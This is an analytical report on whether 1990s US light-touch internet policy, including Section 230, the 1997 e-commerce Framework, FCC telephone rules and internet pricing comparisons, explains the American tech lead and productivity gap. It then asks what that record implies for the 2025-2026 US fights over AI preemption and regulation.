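# How much the internet-era light-touch regulation record tells us about AI

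## Internet policy in the 1990s and the claim made from it

Between 1996 and 1998, the United States Congress and the Clinton administration made a few decisions that kept the commercial internet lightly taxed and lightly regulated, and that protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users wrote. Under this approach, usually called light-touch regulation, a government writes few rules in advance and leaves problems to markets, industry codes and later enforcement. American companies went on to dominate the internet industry. Since about 1995, labour productivity (output per hour worked) has also grown faster in the United States than in Europe, a difference this report calls the "growth gap".

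Many American politicians, think tanks and commentators argue from these facts that light rules produced the companies and the companies produced the growth, so the United States should treat artificial intelligence the same way. They used this argument heavily in 2025 and 2026, mostly in a dispute over whether the federal government should stop states from regulating AI. Popular versions are often imprecise about which laws the United States and Europe passed, and when, so it is best to start with the laws themselves.

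### What the United States enacted

The American rules on user posts grew out of a libel suit. In October 1994 an anonymous user of Prodigy, an early online service with bulletin boards, wrote that the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont had committed fraud in a share offering. The firm sued Prodigy. The case turned on intermediary liability, the legal responsibility of a website or network for what its users post or do, and judges had only the rules for print to guide them. Under those rules, a newspaper was liable for a libel it printed, while a bookseller was liable only for a libel he knew about or had reason to know about. In 1991 a federal court had treated CompuServe, a rival service that did not review posts, as a bookseller. In May 1995 a New York trial court treated Prodigy as a newspaper because it had content guidelines and used screening software and board leaders to enforce them,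 which meant that a service that moderated posts now ran a larger legal risk than one that did not.

Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 to reverse that result, and it became law on 8 February 1996 as part of the Telecommunications Act. Its main provision bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. Another provision protects services that remove material in good faith, the practice that had hurt Prodigy. The section does not shield services from federal criminal law or intellectual property law. It also bars states from enforcing laws that conflict with it, an override of state law by federal law known as preemption.

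Section 230 did not specify whether a service had to act once somebody complained, a question a federal appeals court decided in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). Days after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, an unknown person posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts with jokes about the attack and listed the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with them. Zeran complained to AOL repeatedly as he received abusive calls and death threats, and later sued the company for responding too slowly. The court ruled against him. Its judges reasoned that a bookseller's liability is only one variety of a publisher's liability, so Section 230 blocked both. They also worried that if a complaint were enough to create legal risk, services would delete whatever anyone complained about. Most other courts followed the decision.

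The document that gave all this a philosophy came out on 1 July 1997. *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* was a White House policy paper and bound nobody. Joseph Reagle (1997), in *W3C Activities Related to the US "Framework for Global Electronic Commerce"*, reprinted it with comments for the World Wide Web Consortium, the body that develops the web's technical standards. The administration laid down five principles:

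1. The private sector should lead, and industry should regulate itself "wherever appropriate".
2. Governments should avoid undue restrictions on online commerce, including new taxes, tariffs and bureaucratic procedures.
3. Where government does have to act, it should aim for a "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple legal environment".
4. Governments should recognise what is unique about the internet, and should not assume that the rules for telephones, radio and television fit it.
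5. The same legal principles should hold across state, national and international borders.

The main reason the administration gave was the speed of technological change, which made regulations "likely to be outmoded by the time they are finally enacted". It also feared that other governments would impose licensing, rate regulation, content restrictions and new taxes, and it wanted to prevent these before they became established. It forecast that online commerce might total tens of billions of dollars by the turn of the century, a figure that looks small now.

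The administration's principles came with qualifications that admirers tend to skip. It gave government the jobs of ensuring competition, protecting privacy and intellectual property, and preventing fraud. On electronic payments it rejected rigid rules for the time being and preferred to monitor experiments case by case, but it conceded that markets and self-regulation "alone may not fully address all issues" and that government might have to step in to keep payment systems safe and sound. Self-regulation also had specific content. Reagle described two projects under way at the Consortium. One was a labelling system that let parents filter web pages, which its designers offered as an alternative to government censorship, and the other was a set of tools for expressing privacy preferences. So the policy of the time assumed that industry would build something in place of rules.

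The Internet Tax Freedom Act, one of two statutes that followed in October 1998, barred states and localities from putting new taxes on internet access, taxing online commerce more heavily than other commerce, or taxing the same online sale twice. The ban initially lasted three years, and Congress renewed it several times before making it permanent in 2016. The Act never exempted online purchases from ordinary sales tax, though many people believe it did. Many online sellers avoided collecting that tax because of a 1992 Supreme Court decision about a mail-order company with no premises in the state. The Court overturned that decision in 2018.

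A week after the tax law, Clinton signed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Its section 512 is a safe harbour, a rule that protects an intermediary from lawsuits, and it comes with conditions that Section 230 lacks. A website that hosts users' files escapes damages for their copyright infringement only if it did not know of the infringement, names an agent to receive complaints, removes material promptly after a proper notice, and cuts off repeat offenders. If the user objects, the host restores the file within 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner goes to court. Congress therefore set two different rules for websites within three years, one for libel and most other wrongs and a stricter one for copyright.

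### What Europe enacted

The European Union's first big measure, the Data Protection Directive of October 1995, came before any of these. It required organisations to have a legal ground for handling personal data, gave people a right to see and correct the data held about them, and required each member state to set up an independent supervisory authority. It also restricted the transfer of data to countries without adequate protection. Each member state had until October 1998 to write its own law implementing the directive, so companies faced somewhat different rules in each country.

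Privacy was the part of European policy that worried the Clinton team most. *The Policy Origins of the Digital Revolution* (2024), an essay from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, has as its main source Ira Magaziner, the White House adviser who helped write the 1997 Framework. In a 1999 speech, Magaziner objected that "government privacy boards" would produce a more bureaucratic and inflexible system than the problem needed. The United States then had no general privacy law for business and relied on statutes for particular kinds of data.

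The E-Commerce Directive of June 2000 gave safe harbours from liability to companies that only transmit data, store temporary copies or host users' material. National governments had until January 2002 to implement it. A host avoids liability if it has no knowledge of illegal content and removes it quickly after learning of it. The same condition covers libel, copyright, hate speech and everything else, whereas Congress had chosen an almost unconditional rule for most wrongs and a conditional one for copyright.

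Much of the rest of the directive is in line with the American Framework. Governments may not require a company to get prior permission simply because its service is online, or impose a general duty on hosts to monitor what users post. With some exceptions, a company is subject to the law of its home member state, even when it sells across the Union. The Clinton administration had called for freedom from licensing and consistent rules across borders, and Europe wrote both into law.

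The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the 1995 directive and has applied directly in every member state since 25 May 2018. It allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. The Digital Services Act of 2022 kept the conditional safe harbours and added new duties for platforms. These are the European rules that American critics mention most. Neither can explain how the American lead arose, because both came more than twenty years after the growth gap opened, when Google and Amazon already dominated their markets. Anyone who attributes that lead to European regulation has to rely on the 1995 and 2000 directives, or on rules that were not specific to the internet.

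### One post under both systems

Suppose a user of a local review site falsely writes that a named dentist treats patients while drunk. The dentist emails the site, explains that the claim is false, and asks for the post to be taken down.

In the United States the site can ignore the email. The dentist may sue the author, if she can find him, but Section 230 will normally end a suit against the site early. Even if she wins against the author, the site may not have to delete the post. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018) the Supreme Court of California refused to make the review site Yelp delete reviews that a lower court had found defamatory. Section 230 also protects the site if it chooses to delete the post.

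Under the E-Commerce Directive, the site has no obligation to the dentist until she writes, and no duty to search for libels. Once she emails, it has to judge whether the post is unlawful and, if so, remove it quickly or lose the safe harbour. Losing the safe harbour does not make the site automatically liable, since the dentist still has to win under her own country's defamation law, but the site can no longer get the case thrown out on the ground that somebody else wrote the post. The site has no way of knowing whether the accusation that she drinks is true. Deleting the post costs almost nothing and defending it could be expensive, so the site will probably delete it, and would probably do the same if the accusation were true. The judges in *Zeran* wanted to avoid this incentive, and the American rule does so by leaving people like the dentist to bear the harm from false posts.

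If the post also includes a photograph that the dentist took and owns, she can send the site a copyright notice under section 512 in the United States, and the site has to remove the photograph or lose its protection from copyright liability. For the photograph, American and European hosts are in nearly the same position. How much lighter American law was than European law therefore depended on the kind of legal claim.

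### The claim and the people who make it

Put in full, the argument from the internet to AI has four links:

1. American internet policy was lighter than European policy.
2. That difference caused the rise of American internet companies.
3. Those companies caused the growth gap.
4. The same policy would have the same effect for AI.

Any of these claims could be false while the others are true. American policy could have been lighter on libel and privacy but about equal on copyright and licensing, and heavier elsewhere, such as in the rules that made telephone companies open their networks. American companies could have risen for reasons that have little to do with law. They could owe their existence to Section 230 and still account for only a small part of national productivity, which also depends on how shops, banks and factories work. And all of the claims could be true of the internet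 while AI differs in the respects that matter.

Each causal link can also be partial, and the effect shrinks along the chain. If, to use invented numbers, lighter rules explain 40% of the American lead in internet companies and those companies explain half of the growth gap, then the rules explain 20% of the gap. Someone who says policy "mattered" and someone who calls it a minor factor might both be describing that 20%.

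Much of the political rhetoric is mainly about where the leading companies have their headquarters, so the productivity statistics are beside the point. Stephen Moore, a conservative economic commentator, made perhaps the plainest statement of the claim in an essay for The Washington Times (2025). He wrote that Congress and the Clinton administration "kept internet startups free of regulation, taxes and lawsuits" while Europe regulated, subsidised and taxed. As evidence, he said that America's seven largest technology companies had a higher stock market value than all European companies combined. He then went straight to AI, arguing that government interference could throw away the American advantage over China.

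The essay compresses the history, as accounts of this period often do. Moore dated the choice to the early 1990s, though the measures came between 1996 and 1998. The phrase "free of lawsuits" leaves out copyright. Moore listed Microsoft and Apple among the newcomers that displaced early leaders such as AOL and Netscape, but both companies date from the 1970s and for decades earned most of their money from products that Section 230 hardly affects. Moore may still be right about the direction of the effect, but these problems make the value of seven companies weak evidence for the effect of three or four statutes.

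R Street's version is more careful about the history but just as confident that policy caused the growth. Its 2024 essay credits the policy choices of the 1990s with a digital economy that produced $2.6 trillion of value added in 2022, or 10% of American GDP, and says 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies are American "thanks to these policy choices". It also notes that Magaziner predicted in 1999 that the internet would generate $300 billion of output by 2002, when many experts expected little. His optimism was justified, but a correct forecast of growth does not show that his policy caused it, and R Street gives no estimate of how large the American digital economy would have been under European rules. The essay acknowledges some failures, including Magaziner's expectation that the internet would make censorship "effectively impossible".

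R Street wants Congress to carry four policies over to AI: a default of freedom to build without permission, no new licensing schemes or AI agencies, the repeal of outdated rules, and a national framework that overrides costly state laws. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow there, asked a House committee whether AI would be "born free" as the internet had been or "born inside a regulatory cage", and proposed a moratorium on what he considered excessive AI rules. NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, regularly makes the historical claim that the United States has "traditionally succeeded with a light-touch approach to tech regulation".

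Vice President JD Vance made the European side of the comparison at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and criticised the GDPR and the Digital Services Act for burdening companies. Those laws date from 2016 and 2022, so he was mostly criticising present-day Europe.

Juan Londono, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, draws a narrower lesson. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework*, Londono (2026) argued that experience with other digital technologies shows a regulatory patchwork to be "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". In the *Washington Examiner*, Londono wrote that a light touch still leaves the government things to do and means "avoiding rigid rules that could smother a fast-moving technology". After the November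 2026 elections, Londono (2026) urged lawmakers in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* to use the moment for "sensible, light-touch regulation" that addresses core concerns.

Cato's point about patchworks concerns uniformity, which is separate from lightness, since a country could have one strict national rule or fifty lenient state ones. The American laws of the 1990s were both light and uniform, because Section 230 and the tax moratorium overrode state laws. Even if these laws contributed to the internet's success, we cannot tell from that record which property was responsible. Europe's country-of-origin rule was also an attempt at uniformity.

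Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* draws a different lesson from the same years. It looks to the 1996 Telecommunications Act, the law that contained Section 230, and calls it "an inspired bet" on competition. Congress let telephone and cable companies into each other's markets because digital technology had made the old boundaries pointless. A reader who starts from this example will look for AI policies that keep markets open to newcomers, and may well want more government action.

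The 1997 Framework complicates the last step of the claim. Its fourth principle warned against applying the rules of older media to the internet, because the internet was decentralised and governed from the bottom up. By the same reasoning, a government should look at what is unique about AI before deciding whether the internet's rules fit.

### What the claim is used for

The claim has had its practical effect in a fight over state laws. By mid-2025 state legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills, and the House of Representatives had passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Moore's essay appeared on 26 June, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. In RealClearPolicy's *Congress Missed Chance to Keep America Ahead in AI* (2025), a supporter of the moratorium called the tangle of state bills unmanageable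 for startups and praised the "light-touch regulatory approach" of an earlier congressional framework. Legislators from seven states, including New York, Colorado and Minnesota, opposed the moratorium in an open letter with the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off at the Knees* (Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues). They listed harms they thought states had to be free to address, including deepfake deception, job displacement and the exploitation of vulnerable workers and consumers.

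Republican lawmakers tried again that November and considered using the annual defence spending bill, among other options (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). When legislation stalled, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband programme (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*). The same article reports that Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no power to eliminate state laws.

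On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", a phrase close in spirit to the "minimalist" legal environment of 1997. *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* (McGarry, 2026) welcomed it as a defence against a timid view of technology that was "myopically obsessed with safety" and had taken hold in California, Colorado and New York. EPIC called it "light on protection". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a proposed statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would give way wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC said the agency had no such authority. By then Colorado had replaced the Act with a milder law based on consumer notices, before any court had ruled on suits by the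 Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

The serious bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, departs from the 1990s model. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, after circulating a draft in June that would have overridden state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about dangerous systems. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the act would require the largest developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, to publish risk-management frameworks, submit to independent audits and report safety incidents. Most of these duties apply before any harm occurs,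 whereas Section 230 removed a source of liability and required nothing in return. The act would bar states from adding obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, but would leave alone general law, protections for minors and rules for companies that merely use AI.

The elections of November 2026 gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, and the debate shifted. On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", which makes the federal rule a minimum. If the federal rule gave developers ten days to report an incident, a state could require a report within three days but could not allow thirty. Under a ceiling, a state could do neither. On the same day Senator John Hickenlooper (2026) of Colorado wrote to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, asking for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation"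 and a select committee on AI, and raising the possibility of a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. Van Hollen answered with a plan that includes mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for developers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*). Another senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, had set out six principles for frontier AI in October, including a federal role in testing.

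As of the start of December 2026, Congress has not overridden any state AI law, and on 29 November Broadband Breakfast asked whether a court would rule before Congress passed a statute. The new House takes up the question in January. Londono at Cato expects the administration, which wants to keep a light touch, to veto any strict bill. Hickenlooper counts at most 56 Democratic senators, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes if every senator votes, so a law probably needs a compromise that light-touch supporters can accept.

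### What it would take to test the claim

All of these people are making a causal claim. The claim that Section 230 helped create American internet companies implies that fewer, or smaller, ones would exist if Congress had not passed it. Nobody can observe that alternative history, called the counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it from something they can observe. How far to trust their answer depends on what they use for the estimate.

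Moore and R Street use Europe as a comparison, but Europe differed from the United States in much more than internet law. It had many languages, less venture capital and fewer large companies that already bought and sold software. Each of these differences is a confounder, meaning it could have produced the same outcome even if the laws had been identical.

Difference-in-differences is a common way to reduce the problem. It compares the change in a group that a policy affects with the change over the same period in a similar group that it does not affect. In an invented example, country A passes a law that shields websites from lawsuits and country B does not. The outcome compared is the number of new internet companies per million people each year.

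| | Ten years before the law | Just before the law | Ten years after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (passes the law) | 5 | 10 | 18 |
| Country B (does not) | 4 | 6 | 11 |

Someone who looks only at country A sees a rise from 10 to 18 and credits the law with 8 extra companies. Someone who looks only at the final column sees 18 against 11 and credits it with 7. But B also grew, by 5, with no law at all. If A would have grown by 5 as well, its counterfactual is 15 and the law's effect is 18 minus 15:

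(18 − 10) − (11 − 6) = 3

The method removes any confounder that stays constant, such as A's higher starting level, but not one that changes over the same period. It assumes that A and B would have moved in parallel without the law, and the first column gives reason to doubt that. In the ten years before the law, A grew by 5 and B by 2, so A was already pulling ahead by 3 per decade. It pulled ahead by 3 again afterwards, so if the earlier trend would have continued without the law, the law had no effect.

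The United States adopted its internet measures close together, during a boom in technology investment, and there is only one United States to compare with Europe. Even a careful comparison of their histories cannot separate the effect of Section 230 from that of other American conditions at the time. Better evidence comes from cases where a rule changed for some companies but not for similar ones. Congress created one such case by accident when it excluded copyright from Section 230. Services that mostly risked libel suits got unconditional protection, while services that mostly risked copyright suits got conditional protection, and both kinds raised money from the same investors and sold to the same public.

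## How hands-off US internet policy was

The laws of 1996 to 1998 dealt with companies that did business over the internet. They did not fund the network, and they barely covered the telephone lines that nearly every household used to reach it. Federal officials had been funding the network and regulating the telephone lines for thirty years, so the claim that American policy was light depends a good deal on whether that work is counted as part of it.

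### Public money and the handover of 1995

The internet grew out of ARPANET, a network that the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, started in the late 1960s so that scientists could share computers. In January 1969 ARPA hired the engineering firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman to build the switching machines, and by the end of the year the network connected computers at four sites. ARPA also paid for the development of TCP/IP, the protocols that let separate networks exchange data, and published them for anyone to use. In the mid-1980s the National Science Foundation (NSF) adopted TCP/IP for NSFNET, which linked its supercomputer centres and soon became the internet's backbone. In 1987 NSF gave the backbone contract to a consortium of Michigan universities that worked with IBM and the telephone company MCI. NSF spent about $200 million on the programme between 1986 and 1995.

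NSF at first barred ordinary commercial traffic from its backbone. As it relaxed that policy in the early 1990s, some of the non-profit organisations that had connected universities began selling access to businesses and households, and firms such as PSINet and Sprint ran their own backbones. NSF reduced its funding in steps and shut down the NSFNET backbone on 30 April 1995. By that October, users were paying for about 99% of the internet, according to the OECD study *Information Infrastructure Convergence and Pricing* (Paltridge, 1996).

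In December 1992, Vice President-elect Al Gore wanted the federal government to build new high-capacity networks that would be "then transitioned into private industry", according to *Present at the Creation* (Simon 1998), a history by a retired IBM executive. Less than five years later, the Clinton administration's Framework gave private companies the lead. Simon attributes the change to the web, which grew too fast for the government to stay ahead. He approved of the change, but he also called ARPANET and NSFNET "creatures of the federal government".

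By Paltridge's figures, the United States had about 430,000 internet hosts (computers connected directly to the network) in July 1991 and just under 4.3 million in July 1995. This tenfold growth came before Section 230, the Framework and the tax moratorium, so those measures may have sustained the boom but cannot have started it. Public research money cannot fully explain the American lead either, because the web came from CERN, a laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund.

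### Following a call through the telephone rules

In 1995 a typical home user plugged a modem into the telephone socket, dialled an internet provider's local number, and kept the call open for the whole session. Regulators had limited what the telephone company could do at each of these steps.

AT&T, which owned most of the American telephone system, used to forbid customers to attach equipment made by anyone else. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) struck down that ban in 1968 in a case about the Carterfone, a device that connected telephones to two-way radios. It later wrote technical standards, and any manufacturer that met them could sell modems and other equipment for the network without AT&T's consent.

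AT&T could have sold data services itself and kept the best lines for its own customers. Bernard Strassburg, who ran the FCC's telephone bureau, had begun to worry about this by late 1966. According to the website History of Computer Communications, he realised that people would want to connect computers over the telephone network in ways that AT&T was certain to resist. The FCC responded with three long proceedings, the Computer Inquiries.

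1. In Computer I, which ran from 1966 to 1971, it tried to separate computers that ran the telephone network from computers that processed customers' data. A telephone company that wanted to sell data processing had to do so through a separate business.
2. In Computer II, which it decided in 1980, it drew the line by type of service. "Basic" service meant carrying a signal from one place to another, and stayed under regulation. "Enhanced" service meant anything that stored or processed the information, and went unregulated. AT&T could sell enhanced services only through a separate subsidiary, which had to buy its lines on the terms that competitors got.
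3. In Computer III, from 1985, it kept the two categories but began to replace separate subsidiaries with duties to open up parts of the network to rivals.

Internet access counted as an enhanced service, so providers needed no licence and faced no price control, while the companies whose lines they depended on were subject to both requirements. Cannon (2003) concluded in *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries* that the FCC's decisions "certainly contributed" to the internet's success.

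Other scholars doubt that the Inquiries deserve so much credit. Blevins (2016), in *The FCC and the "Pre-Internet"*, notes that the FCC did not finish Computer II until 1980, after data services had already taken off. He gives more weight to lesser-known decisions of the 1960s and 1970s that let customers attach devices, connect private networks, and share or resell lines, and most of all to the threat of new competitors. He reads the 1980 order as partly deregulatory, since it helped AT&T expand into new markets. He still credits government intervention, arguing that the open internet depended on "aggressive regulatory enforcement over many years", all of it aimed at the physical network. Blevins wrote as a supporter of net neutrality rules, which would extend that kind of regulation to broadband, but the older decisions he cites are on record.

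The provider's costs depended on another FCC decision. When Americans called long distance, their long-distance company paid the local telephone company at each end a fee for every minute. The FCC set up these access charges in 1983 and exempted enhanced services from them, even though much of their traffic crossed state lines. In 1987 it proposed to end the exemption, but it gave up after computer users protested against what they called a "modem tax", and it confirmed the exemption in 1997. Internet providers could thus rent ordinary business lines by the month. In the mid-1990s the charge was roughly three cents a minute at each end. At that rate a customer who spent 30 hours a month online would have cost the provider an extra

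30 × 60 × $0.03 = $54

In December 1996 America Online (AOL), the biggest provider, began offering unlimited use for $19.95 a month. It could not have offered that price if it had owed $54 for this kind of customer.

Reed Hundt chaired the FCC from 1993 to 1997. In his chapter of *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* (Jamison, ed., 2026), he writes that the FCC assured firms they could use local lines for internet calls without paying anything to the Bell companies, the regional monopolies left by the 1984 break-up of AT&T. That is too strong, because providers did pay rent for their lines. He thinks the Bells could have charged far more, but they needed the FCC's approval to sell long-distance service and did not want to be seen slowing the internet.

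Hundt also describes a subsidy that few people noticed. When two local phone companies exchanged calls, the caller's company paid the other for completing the call. Internet providers received calls all day and made none, so the companies serving them took in more than they paid out. The Bells had set the rate well above cost, and Hundt says this "subsidized internet access". He has an interest in showing that his agency mattered, but here he admits a distortion that its critics could use against it.

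State commissions regulated local phone prices, and in most of the country a household could pay a flat monthly fee for unlimited local calls. For decades, high long-distance rates had helped cover the cost of cheap local service. This arrangement suited people who wanted to stay online for hours, though nobody had designed it for the internet.

### A month online in 1995

The bills below estimate what a home user paid for 30 one-hour sessions a month, based on prices Paltridge collected from 25 countries. They combine the provider's fee in August 1995 with telephone prices from January 1995, and spread set-up costs over several years. All amounts are in US dollars, adjusted for differences in price levels between countries.

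| | Provider's fee | Line rental | Daytime calls | Total, daytime | Evening calls | Total, evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 20.64 | 11.32 | 0 | 31.96 | 0 | 31.96 |
| New York City | 20.64 | 14.28 | 72.00 | 106.92 | 43.20 | 78.12 |
| UK (BT, with discounts) | 14.67 | 18.72 | 71.10 | 104.49 | 25.95 | 59.34 |
| Finland | 18.85 | 17.80 | 23.76 | 60.41 | 0 | 36.65 |
| Germany | 162.09 | 11.08 | 31.33 | 204.50 | 15.67 | 188.84 |

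A British user paid less than a Floridian for internet access itself but more than three times as much in total during the day, because BT charged about $2.37 an hour for local calls. The Floridian paid nothing extra for another hour online. New Yorkers, who had no flat-rate option, paid slightly more than the British. Florida and New York had the same federal internet policy, so the difference between them comes from the local telephone tariff.

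Most of the German bill is the provider's fee rather than per-minute call charges. The figure is probably too high for an ordinary household, because Paltridge used the prices of EUnet, a Europe-wide network that sold mainly to businesses in some countries. In Spain, the service that EUnet recommended to the general public instead of its own cost $35 for 30 hours, while EUnet's cost $345. Even so, provider fees were nearly three times as high on average in countries where one telephone company had a monopoly on the lines, which Paltridge attributes to the prices that monopolies charged providers for capacity.

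In October 1999, peak-rate internet access still cost more in Britain than in the United States. The Register's *UK Net access as cheap as US* (1999) put 40 hours at $105.61 in Britain and $37.30 in the United States. Going from 20 hours to 40 added about $45 to the British bill and $2 to the American one.

Paltridge found that the telephone part of people's bills depended more on the old structure of local call prices than on competition. His main comparison, though, was between countries with competing telephone networks and countries with monopolies, and those with competition had five times as many hosts per head. In July 2000, the OECD compared internet use by call pricing instead. Countries without per-minute charges had 6.1 times as many hosts per head as the others, and 5.8 times as many of the secure servers that online shops use to take payments.

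These ratios are large, but both come from comparing a small number of very different countries. The leading countries without per-minute charges were the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which are rich and mostly English-speaking, and most of the early web was in English. Mexico did not charge by the minute either, but it had few hosts. Norway had per-minute calls, a monopoly and a daytime bill of $118, yet it was among the four countries with the most widespread internet access. Cheap calls very probably increased the time Americans spent online, since an extra hour cost nothing. It is much harder to say how much they contributed to the number of internet companies.

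Flat-rate calling did not always need a regulator. Videotron, a British cable company trying to win telephone customers from BT, let its customers call local internet providers free in the evening. That cut the bill for 30 hours of evening use to about $25, less than in Florida.

### Line sharing and the Microsoft case

Videotron had its own cables, but most would-be competitors did not. The 1996 Telecommunications Act required established local telephone companies, including the Bells, to lease parts of their networks to rivals, and the FCC drew up the pricing rules. Making private companies help their competitors in this way is far from light-touch regulation.

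Hundt regards the sharing rules as necessary for competition. Jamison, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, and Thierer of R Street think they were the worst part of the Act, because they led to years of litigation and did little for competition or innovation. The economist John Mayo, another contributor to the same volume, says the Act's effects are hard to assess because it coincided with the arrival of the internet and mobile phones. The sharing rules were a form of regulation whether or not they worked.

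Europe was slower than the United States to make phone companies share their local lines. A few countries, including Germany, had already opened theirs, but the European Commission's *Unbundled Access to the Local loop* (2000) came four years after the American Act, and a binding rule for the whole Union took effect in January 2001. The positions later reversed, as the FCC dropped most sharing duties for broadband between 2003 and 2005 while European regulators kept theirs. Whether American or European telecoms policy looks more hands-off therefore depends on the year.

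The US government also sued Microsoft, then the most powerful company in computing. Netscape's browser, whose main author had worked on the Mosaic browser at an NSF-funded supercomputer centre in Illinois, was the most popular way to use the web in the mid-1990s. Microsoft feared that programmers would start writing software for the browser, which would make it less important for a computer to run Windows. It built its own browser into Windows and used contracts with computer makers and internet providers to keep Netscape out.

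The Justice Department and 20 states sued Microsoft in May 1998, ten months after the Framework appeared. A trial judge ruled against the company and in June 2000 ordered it to split in two. A year later the appeals court agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly but threw out the break-up order. The settlement that followed barred Microsoft from punishing computer makers that promoted rival software and required it to share technical information with competitors. The settlement came too late for Netscape, which AOL had bought in 1999. It may have helped later companies that needed to reach Windows users, such as Google, but nobody knows what Microsoft would have done without the lawsuit.

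The Computer Inquiries and the sharing rules are better examples than the antitrust case of American policy being heavier than its admirers say. They set in advance what telephone companies could sell, through what kind of subsidiary, and who they had to open their lines to. An antitrust suit is enforcement after the fact, which light-touch regulation allows.

### What light-touch advocates mean

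Thierer answers this well in an essay on AI policy, where he discusses the Computer Inquiries himself and calls the line between basic and enhanced services a "policy firewall", with regulators watching the old monopolies on one side and search engines, social media and smartphones "born free" on the other. He and others who praise a light touch mean the treatment of online services and content, and there the record largely supports them. Hundt, who wants more regulation of AI, agrees that the government decided "not to regulate the internet at the FCC or anywhere in government". In a working paper, the FCC staff lawyer Oxman (1999) likewise distinguished regulated communications services from the unregulated internet that travelled over them.

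Advocates can also cite the Framework, which said that private sector leadership "accounts for the explosive growth of the Internet today". The administration that wrote it had at first wanted to build the network itself, so this was a change of mind. Much of the telephone regulation existed to contain a monopoly that earlier governments had protected. On this view, Washington intervened mostly to correct problems it had helped create, and a market without such a monopoly would need less intervention.

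The case that US policy was hands-off is strongest for ordinary online commerce. Congress did try to regulate content. The same 1996 Act made it a crime to send indecent material to minors over the internet, and the Supreme Court struck this down in June 1997, so part of the freedom of the 1990s internet came from judges. The Framework, published days later, favoured filters and self-regulation, but it was less hands-off about security. *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997), a client newsletter from the law firm Wiley, Rein & Fielding, noted that exporters of strong encryption would still have to provide for "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain the means of decoding a message.

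A larger difficulty is that the two sides of the firewall were connected. AOL chose its flat price freely, but could afford it because a regulator had kept the Bell companies from charging by the minute. Blevins points out more generally that people who cite the deregulatory half of the Computer Inquiries ignore its often unspoken assumption that the network underneath would stay heavily regulated. The access-charge exemption belongs on both sides because it freed internet providers from a fee by limiting what the Bell companies could charge.

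The US government showed clear restraint in some areas. It closed its own backbone and left the business to private firms, required no licences for websites or internet providers, and shielded them from most suits over users' posts. But it also clearly intervened. It funded research, gave customers the right to attach modems, imposed separation rules, required telephone companies to share their lines, and set up a subsidy for connecting schools and libraries that was costing telephone customers $1.2 billion by 1998. "Light touch" fairly describes how the United States treated online companies, but not its internet policy as a whole. In the late 1990s, it regulated local telephone networks more strictly than much of Europe did.

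US policy was therefore hands-off on liability and privacy but not on the network. Hundt concludes from these years that AI needs an expert commission like the FCC, while Thierer and Jamison conclude that such a commission would repeat the FCC's mistakes. Part of the record supports each view. Treating AI as the United States treated the internet requires deciding which companies, if any, are in the position the Bells were in, and whether to regulate them.

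## What productivity statistics and firm data say about the gap

Even if light rules created America's internet companies, it would not follow that those companies caused the growth gap. Statistical offices record output and hours worked for each industry, so economists can see which industries produced the American lead and whether they include companies like Google and Facebook.

### Size and timing

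Europe was still catching up in the early 1990s. Output per hour grew by 2.3% a year in Europe and 1.3% in the United States between 1980 and 1995. Annual growth then fell to 1.4% in Europe and rose to 2.2% in the United States between 1995 and 2006, according to research cited in *Americans Do IT Better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012).

The American and euro-area economies both slowed after the 2008 financial crisis, and the productivity gap between them began to widen quickly again in the late 2010s. *Rewiring Europe's Productivity Framework* (van Ark, 2026) estimates that an hour of work produced $88 of output in the United States and $79 in the euro area in 2018, and $102 and $81 in 2025, measured in 2024 dollars. The euro area fell from 90% of the American level to 79% in those seven years. In 2025, France, Germany and the Netherlands were $8 to $13 behind the United States, and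 Italy and Spain were $28 to $29 behind.

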